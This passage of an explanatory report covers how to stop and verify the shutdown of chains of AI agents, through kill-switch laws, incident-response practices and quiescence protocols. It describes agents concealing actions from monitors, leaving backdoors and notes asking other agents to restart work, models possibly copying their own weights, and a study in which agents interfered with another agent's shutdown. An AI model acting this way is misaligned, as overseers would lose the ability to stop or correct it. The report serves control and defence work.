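Outsiders may also be able to rely on authority they reasonably believe still exists, which lawyers call *apparent authority*. Suppose V has been ordering test equipment in the first company's name. If R1 cancels V's permission at noon and V places another order at one o'clock, the first company may have to pay unless somebody has warned the supplier. The first company should therefore notify both the partner and the businesses V deals with.

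### Contracts and uncooperative partners

Often the partner is not a legal agent and simply provides a service, so the first company's rights depend on their contract. A clause that only ended the service might leave X running. A more useful clause would require the partner to:

- end V and everything V started within a set time
- cancel the credentials it gave them
- keep their logs and list what it stopped
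- impose the same terms on any other company it uses for the work.

The time limit should reflect how fast the agents work.

A contract binds only the parties to it, so X's model provider would have no contractual duty to the first company. If the partner refuses to act, the first company can claim damages or ask a court to order the partner to stop the agents. Even an urgent order could take days, and enforcing it in another country could take much longer. A lawsuit like California's against OpenAI comes far too late to stop an attack. California sued on 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

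If the partner won't cooperate, the first company has to rely on what it controls. It can keep its fence in place, replace any keys V may have seen, and warn others who deal with V. X could still use files that V had already copied.

Blycha and colleagues argue that current standards for connecting agents can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or organisation, with legal terms that software checks as the agent acts. If the partner had registered X, the first company could find out who is legally responsible for it. The register would be much less useful against an agent that nobody had registered.

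### What the laws and bills would reach

A law can reach companies that never signed a contract, but its effect on a chain depends on what it requires them to shut down:

| Measure | What it covers | Copies and modified versions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The largest models | Included if the developer controls them | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Expensive AI systems with large commercial revenue | Not mentioned | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
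| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models sold in the US | Unclear from the sponsor's description | Fast passage blocked on 16 September 2026 |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Large developers' models | Unclear from the governor's summary | Not binding without a new law |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties | In force, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet |

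SB 1047 came closest to covering a chain. It defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, some copies with further training, and copies combined with other software. An agent that the developer ran on its own servers might have counted. F would have counted only if it began as a copy of the model, because learning from a model's outputs did not make F a derivative.

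The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud hosts, to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed SB 53 in 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control.

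The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. If the Act covered the model behind E, an order could cut off V, but X would continue unless its own provider also received an order.

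The bill does not mention subagents. Its definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI, so a court might decide that an agent counts as one. But the $100 million test is based on the cost of developing the system, and most agents cost far less to build than the models they call.

A hidden subagent could still lead to an emergency order. The Department of Homeland Security could issue one if a system had concealed its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The order could require any proportionate action, which might include finding the subagent.

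Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and, where feasible, tell users how the order might affect them. The partner could then learn why V had lost its model.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times that amount. For a company earning $50 billion a year from the system, it would be only about 15 per cent of daily revenue from the system.

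Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, but that attack began during a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that companies might meet the government's minimum standard and do no more. A company ordered to turn off its model could do so without looking for scripts that its customers' agents had left behind.

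Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the company to decide when to use the kill switch, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed the bill through the Senate, arguing that Congress should first understand the technology better. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

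Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, concerns agents more directly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would have NIST develop ways to discover and control agents, including guidelines on tracking them and verifying who built them. That could help a company find X, but guidelines alone would not give the company the power to stop X. Two House members announced the proposal on 9 September but had not introduced it a week later.

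In his executive order of 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom asked for advice on a shutdown requirement but did not impose one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports. Under the recommendations that followed in November, developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

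CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would use its proposed shutdown power when companies refused to act, and that legislators could propose bills from 7 December. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court.

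The EU AI Act gives duties to both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The provider must design the system so that a person can stop it in a safe state. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Withdrawal* prevents a system from reaching new customers, while *recall* means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it for them. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and tell the provider.

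P and V probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because they do ordinary planning and coding. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind E, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But the Act doesn't mention subagents, and recalling a model wouldn't stop J or C.

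### The response practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices are not limited to systems more capable than people. The title uses the term "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order told US agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

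The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, but can also apply to those that deploy them. The lawyer Frances Green predicts in the National Law Review that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If so, they could affect contracts and court cases without becoming law.

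The response and recovery practices would apply to the example as follows:

| Subject | What the practices recommend | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents | Pause them and investigate whether they were involved | Check other planners that R1 started from the same files as P |
| Credentials | Revoke those the agent accessed | Replace R1's keys and any others that B found |
| Hidden means of return | Remove backdoors in code and hidden communication channels | Search C for a backdoor, and look for messages asking other agents to restart the work |
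| Rebuilding | Rebuild compromised environments from verified versions of the model, harness and tool settings | Set up clean machines instead of repairing the ones that A and B used |
| Restarting | Test the monitors and shutdown controls, and check that they would have caught the incident | Replay B's actions before allowing a new coding agent to start |

Replacing only the keys that R1 issued would not be enough if B had read keys that someone else issued. Rebuilding similarly protects against backdoors that investigators missed, provided the restored version doesn't contain them.

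Recovery needs extra care if the incident happened during training, because the model may have learned from it. The practices recommend a recovery process that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. For example, penalising a model only when a monitor catches it misbehaving might teach it to avoid the monitor.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody, not even an attacker, told it to take. So if A had followed malicious instructions from a website, its actions would not be a control incident. The company would still need to replace keys and rebuild machines, so it makes sense to follow the same steps in either case.

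### Organisations that never ran the agent

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the practices leave out the victims. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at more than 80. About half affected an outside organisation, and he writes that none of those organisations was training or testing an agent at the time.

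Under the practices, an AI company should revoke the credentials it controls. His strongest point is that if V had created a login token in a customer's system, only the customer might be able to cancel it. He advises affected organisations to look for new app permissions, changed code, notes to other agents and *webhooks*, which automatically send a message to another system when something happens.

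Mitiga also has a commercial interest, because it sells security services to companies that might be affected. Its co-founder's own estimate of more than 80 incidents is hard to check. The point about credentials doesn't depend on it, because that point follows from who controls each system.

The practices address part of his objection by recommending notifying every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their responders. But notification helps only if the AI company knows whom its agents affected, and some notices in 2026 took months to arrive. NIST has also said that later work may cover agents more fully.

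### Open-weight copies

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. If X used one of these *open-weight* models on the partner's own computers, no model provider could refuse X's requests. The developer could remove the weights from its website and ask other sites to do the same, but everyone who had already downloaded them would still have a copy.

No single party can recall all of those copies. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and 99 per cent agreed to delete it, 100 copies would remain, and any of their owners could publish the weights again. A developer might also have no record of who held a copy, especially if people had shared it.

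SB 1047 would have required developers to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, so they would not have had to recall downloaded copies. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, and might not apply to a developer that only publishes weights. Homeland Security would have to consider how developers release weights when it updated the bill's definitions, but new definitions would not give anyone control of existing copies.

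A closed model could present the same problem if somebody stole its weights or an agent copied them. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices list copied weights and unmonitored use of a model as particular concerns. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research, published in October 2026, suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

Storing a copy is easier than running it, since a large model may need expensive hardware. If the partner rented that hardware, the cloud host could still shut the copy down. If the partner owned the hardware, the first company could block X's requests to its own services and ask others to do the same, but X could keep working on anything already stored on the partner's computers.

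## Checking that the shutdown is complete

X may still be running on the partner's computers, so the operator can't assume that the shutdown worked. The goal is *quiescence*, the state in which no withdrawn permission can still produce a new effect. The usual signs that an agent has stopped don't prove that the system has reached this state.

### Three signs that can mislead

Suppose V has reserved £5,000 of test equipment in the first company's name, and B sends V a message telling it to confirm the order. The operator stops B while the message is on its way:

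| Time | What happens | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00:00 | B's message joins a queue for V | Nothing |
| 15:00:01 | B's harness accepts a cancellation | Cancellation confirmed |
| 15:00:02 | The login service withdraws B's token | Token withdrawn |
| 15:00:03 | B's process ends | Process ended |
| 15:00:10 | V reads the message and confirms the order | Nothing |

Everything the operator sees is accurate, but none of it concerns the message, which had already left B, or the supplier, which checked V's permission at the time of the reservation and doesn't check again. Zhu and Wang use a similar case to show that these three signs can't establish quiescence, even together.

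Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* makes the same point about payments. After stopping an agent, a business still has to find out whether a payment the agent requested is pending, has gone through or can still be stopped.

### Detecting when a group of programs has finished

Computer scientists have long studied a related problem called *distributed termination detection*. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) considered a task that starts on one machine and spreads as machines send each other work. They wanted the first machine to be able to detect when all the work was finished.

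In their method, every message must eventually receive a signal in return. A machine can return most signals at any time, but it returns the signal for the message that first gave it work only after it has finished its own work and received a signal for every message it sent.

In the worked example, X would signal V, V would signal B, and B would signal P. If V's message to X were still in transit, V would be missing a signal, so it couldn't send its last signal to B. B then couldn't send its last signal to P, so P would have to keep waiting.

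Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the first machine receives all its signals soon after the work finishes, and never before. The method works even if machines pass work in circles or receive more work after finishing. But ending B in a shutdown would destroy its record of missing signals, so something outside the agents, such as the harness, would have to keep that record.

Friedemann Mattern developed methods in 1987 that count messages instead. A collector asks each agent how many messages it has sent and received, but a single count can mislead because the agents answer at different times:

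| Agent, in the order asked | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

V answered the collector before B's message arrived. V then received the message, asked B a question and gave X some work. B received the question before answering the collector, but X answered before the work arrived. The totals match even though X is about to start.

The solution is to count twice and accept the result only if every agent is idle both times and all four totals are equal. Here, a second count would show that the agents had sent three messages, so the collector would know that the work hadn't finished.

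Both methods assume that an idle program stays idle until it receives a message, but a timer can start J without one. A surviving credential is also a problem, since anyone with a copy can use it after every known agent is idle. The methods can also wrongly indicate that a shutdown is incomplete, because S may be busy with R2's work long after R1's permission has lost all effect.

### The quiescence protocol

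Zhu and Wang therefore combine message accounting with fences. Their protocol tests whether one root's withdrawn permission can still cause a new effect, regardless of whether agents are busy with other work. It has five steps:

1. *Retire the root.* Each permission carries a version number. The operator moves R1 from version 7 to version 8 in a permanent record, and nobody can then issue, extend or pass on permissions under version 7.
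2. *Freeze the list of endpoints.* An endpoint here is any computer or service that work under R1 could reach. The entry that retires version 7 also fixes this list, the connections between endpoints, and the list of messages already sent under version 7.
3. *Install fences.* Every system where an action can take effect begins to refuse version 7, and records in its own log when it started doing so.
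4. *Account for every message in transit.* Each message on the frozen list must have exactly one outcome. Either a known task accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
5. *Combine local certificates.* Each endpoint signs a statement of its fence, its remaining work, and the messages it sent and received. A verifier checks the statements together.

Retiring R1 would not by itself stop V's order, because V already had permission. If the supplier installed its fence at 15:00:20, 10 seconds after accepting the order, it would have to issue a receipt identifying the order and showing that it came before the fence. The operator could still certify quiescence, because the protocol accounts for earlier effects without undoing them. If V tried to confirm the order at 15:00:21, the fence would block it.

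The supplier uses its own log to decide which came first, so its clock doesn't have to match R1's. This avoids disputes about actions taken while news of the withdrawal is spreading.

In step 4, the verifier matches individual message numbers instead of comparing totals, because the totals could still agree if one message disappeared and another arrived twice.

Local certificates are not enough without this matching. Just after sending its message, B's computer could correctly report that it had nothing left to send, and V's computer could correctly report an empty queue just before the message arrived. V would still be about to place the order.

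The verifier also checks that the certificates refer to the same withdrawal and together cover every endpoint. The certificates can arrive in any order. If an endpoint signs two conflicting statements, the verifier keeps both on record and can't certify that withdrawal.

### Alternative and joint permissions

Some work needs permission from only one of several roots, while other work needs several roots to agree. The protocol records each smallest set of roots that would be enough. In the table, D is a finance director who can approve a payment alone:

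| Record | Meaning | After R1 withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| {R1} | Only R1 can authorise the work | The work has to stop |
| {R1}, {R2} | Either root is enough | The work can continue under R2 after a new check |
| {R1, R2} | Both roots must agree | The work has to stop |
| {R1, R2}, {D} | Both roots together, or D alone | The work can continue under D after a new check |

These records handle the joint permissions that VERA's calculation gets wrong.

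The protocol also records which set the work is using now. Suppose A and R2 have both asked S to track a supplier's prices, and S is doing so under R1's permission. The record is {R1}, {R2}, with {R1} in use. R2's permission doesn't automatically take over when R1 withdraws. S has to be *rebound* to R2, which means that the system:

- checks that R2's permission is current and sufficient for this task
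- replaces R1 with R2 in a single step, so that S never works under neither permission
- keeps the task and its limits exactly as they were
- issues a receipt that nobody can use for another task.

Authorising S doesn't authorise W. If W is helping with the same task, it has to be part of the same replacement or pass its own check. Otherwise, S could use R2's permission to keep R1's unrelated work running.

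### Three verdicts

The verifier can reach three verdicts:

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every endpoint has a working fence and has accounted for its work and messages | Rely on the result for R1, within the listed endpoints |
| Not-Quiescent | Something can still act under R1, or a required record is definitely absent | Stop or rebind the work, or resolve the missing record |
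| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | Get better evidence or isolate the endpoint |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If one endpoint reports a live task and another doesn't reply, the verdict is Not-Quiescent.

A timeout never counts as success. If V's host has not replied after an hour, it may have nothing left to report, or it may have lost its connection while V kept working. Waiting longer doesn't show which of these happened. Zhu and Wang also rule out accepting a majority vote or an agent's own statement that it has stopped.

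Under the protocol, an expired lease counts as evidence if the service uses a trusted clock and the operator has accounted for any permissions derived from the lease.

However, the operator might never get a certificate under these rules. Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol eventually produces one if all endpoints recover and report, all messages reach an outcome, and all remaining work stops or moves to another root. An endpoint that stays unreachable can permanently prevent the protocol from producing a certificate.

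### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases. Seven of them tested whether an action could still take effect if a worker program had scheduled it before the shutdown began:

| Controls in place | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Root retired, but no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Root retired and fence installed | 2 | Refused in both |
| Root retired and fence installed, then a restart or an attempt by a program with old records | 2 | Refused in both |

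In the cases that compared these controls, the worker confirmed the cancellation before attempting the action, so the different outcomes were due to the fence rather than the timing of the cancellation. The other ten cases included tests of missing evidence, joint permissions and moving work to another root. All 17 cases had the expected outcome.

Zhu and Wang also altered the test records in 44 ways. They recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering, so a checker could detect the changes only by finding that the recorded events broke the rules. A separately written checker rejected all 44.

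These results show that the program follows its design in the cases Zhu and Wang chose. They built the program, the tests and the checker themselves. The tests ran without any outside provider, and the "effects" were harmless records. We do not yet know whether real suppliers and cloud hosts would provide the evidence the protocol needs.

The mathematical proof covers more situations than the tests but depends on strong assumptions. The list of endpoints must be complete, every action must pass through a listed fence, and the systems that supply evidence must be trustworthy. If V's host is on the list and doesn't reply, the verdict is Indeterminate, but if the host is missing from the list because nobody knew about it, the verifier could wrongly return Quiescent. An operator should therefore report the estimated number of unrecorded items alongside the verdict.

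### When V's host supplies no evidence

Suppose the first company has finished its part of the shutdown, but the partner won't share its logs or confirm that it has installed a fence:

| Endpoint | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First company's computers | P, A and B have ended, and J has no schedule or trigger | Complete |
| Services that S uses | A receipt for S's move to R2, and a fence against R1 | Complete |
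| First company's databases and payment system | Fences, and receipts for earlier actions | Complete |
| V's host | None | Unknown |

The overall verdict is Indeterminate. The partner may have already stopped V and X, or X may have an action scheduled for midnight. The first company would see the same evidence either way. Zhu and Wang use this reasoning to prove that no verifier could always give the right answer. A verifier that returned Quiescent would be wrong if X had a scheduled action, while one that never did would fail to certify a shutdown that had worked.

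The verdict would change to Not-Quiescent if the partner sent a list showing that X was still running under R1. It could change to Quiescent if the partner sent a complete list of V's remaining work, including X, and showed that every route to a new effect was closed.

If every route into the first company's databases and payment system passes through a fence, V and X can't use R1's permission to make new changes there. The operator can report this about those systems in the meantime, but it doesn't prove that everything under R1 has stopped.

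### Receipts from the systems that enforce a withdrawal

An operator may also receive confirmation that a withdrawal of permission has arrived even though the systems that should enforce it haven't changed. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied this problem in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, looking at tool *gateways*, programs that check an agent's permission before passing on its request. Gateways often keep a copy of the permission, so they have to be notified when someone withdraws it. Liu and Yu also worked on VERA.

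They divide a withdrawal into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | The withdrawal message has joined a queue |
| C2 | A receiving service has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving service has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the permission and issued a receipt |
| C5 | Nothing has taken effect under the permission during a set observation period |

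In the main experiment, two receiving services each passed withdrawals to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one service and its gateways. That service still acknowledged and stored the withdrawal, but its gateways let through all 112 of the test's 225 requests that were sent to them, and all 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and when the researchers rebuilt the system on a separate set of 16 servers. After they restored the connection and the withdrawal reached the gateways, all 225 requests failed.

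The 49.8 per cent figure reflects how the researchers divided the requests between gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often withdrawals fail in real companies. But the experiment shows that an operator who stops checking at C3 could miss a large failure.

Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent that could change its plans in response to each result. It attempted ten tasks twice under each condition:

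| State of the withdrawal | Later requests | Requests allowed | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced by every gateway | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored but not enforced | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made fewer requests when the gateways refused them, partly because it sometimes gave up, so the two rows cover different sets of requests. The test used one model, which completed few of the tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how much damage a more capable agent would do.

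Even a full set of gateway receipts doesn't show that a withdrawal was complete, because an agent may act before the last gateway enforces it. The withdrawal was complete in only one of eight small test cases. Treating C3 as completion gave seven false successes, and treating C4 as completion gave five. A monitor that required every stage gave none, and it kept a violation on record even if the missing receipt arrived later. As with the quiescence tests, the researchers built both the cases and the monitor.

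This monitor shows less than a quiescence certificate does. It covers a fixed list of gateways and requests during a fixed period, so it can't show that J won't run after that period ends. An operator could use its receipts as evidence that a fence is working, but would still need to account for messages, schedules and other surviving work.

### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test its shutdown procedures before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation tells agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and have stopped acting. The article recommends testing agents as a team, because separate tests can miss what they do together.

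Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a 2026 study of 17 models in which an agent could interfere with another agent's shutdown. Agents interfered in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent in control experiments. The tests took place in controlled environments, so they don't show how often deployed agents would interfere.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a practical drill. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes, including a queued account update and an unsent message to a supplier. Someone withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. An independent check then establishes whether the queued actions and child tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work, and whether the logs recorded what happened.

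In the worked example, the company could run test copies of the agents and have someone outside the shutdown team plant 20 harmless jobs. These could include a queued message, a nightly script, a trigger like J's, a program that uses a copied key, and a task on the partner's computers. Each job would add a labelled entry to a test database. One test agent should ignore every order to stop, so the drill tests the fences as well as the agents' cooperation.

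An assessor could require four measurements:

| Measurement | Example result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the stop order to the last effect | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Jobs due after the assessor stops watching |
| Share of planted jobs found | 18 of 20 | Kinds of job that nobody thought to plant |
| Restarts during a waiting period | 1 in 48 hours | Jobs that run once a month |
| Interruptions to work that should continue | 2 of R2's requests | Problems that appear only when the system is busy |

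The time to the last effect should come from the logs of the systems where actions take effect, not from the agents' confirmations. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that the acceptable time depends on the operation, and that operators should also show they can continue essential work without the AI system. Measuring interruptions also matters, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by turning everything off.

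Finding 18 of 20 jobs is a rate of 90 per cent, but with so few jobs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. Even a team that found all 20 might miss as many as one in seven similar jobs. The assessor should also report each kind of job separately, because the overall rate can hide a specific weakness, such as finding every running agent but missing both scheduled scripts.

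The waiting period has to be longer than the gap between runs of any job the drill is meant to catch. J runs every night, so a check that ended after six hours could miss it. For monthly jobs, the assessor could move the test system's clock forward instead of waiting. Restarting the computers during this period would also reveal programs that launch at startup.

The assessor could also block one connection without telling the shutdown team, as Liu and colleagues did. The correct report would then be Indeterminate until the team found another source of evidence. A team that reported success would fail this part of the drill even if every job had stopped, because it didn't have enough evidence to know that.

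Lu recommends an independent verifier whose criteria and records the agents can't change. The verifier should check again whenever the relevant settings change. For example, a new model provider might add a backup endpoint that wasn't tested in the previous drill. California's executive order of September 2026 also called for ongoing independent checks of shutdown mechanisms, according to Financial Express. In a real emergency, the operator should stop the agents first and run these checks afterwards.
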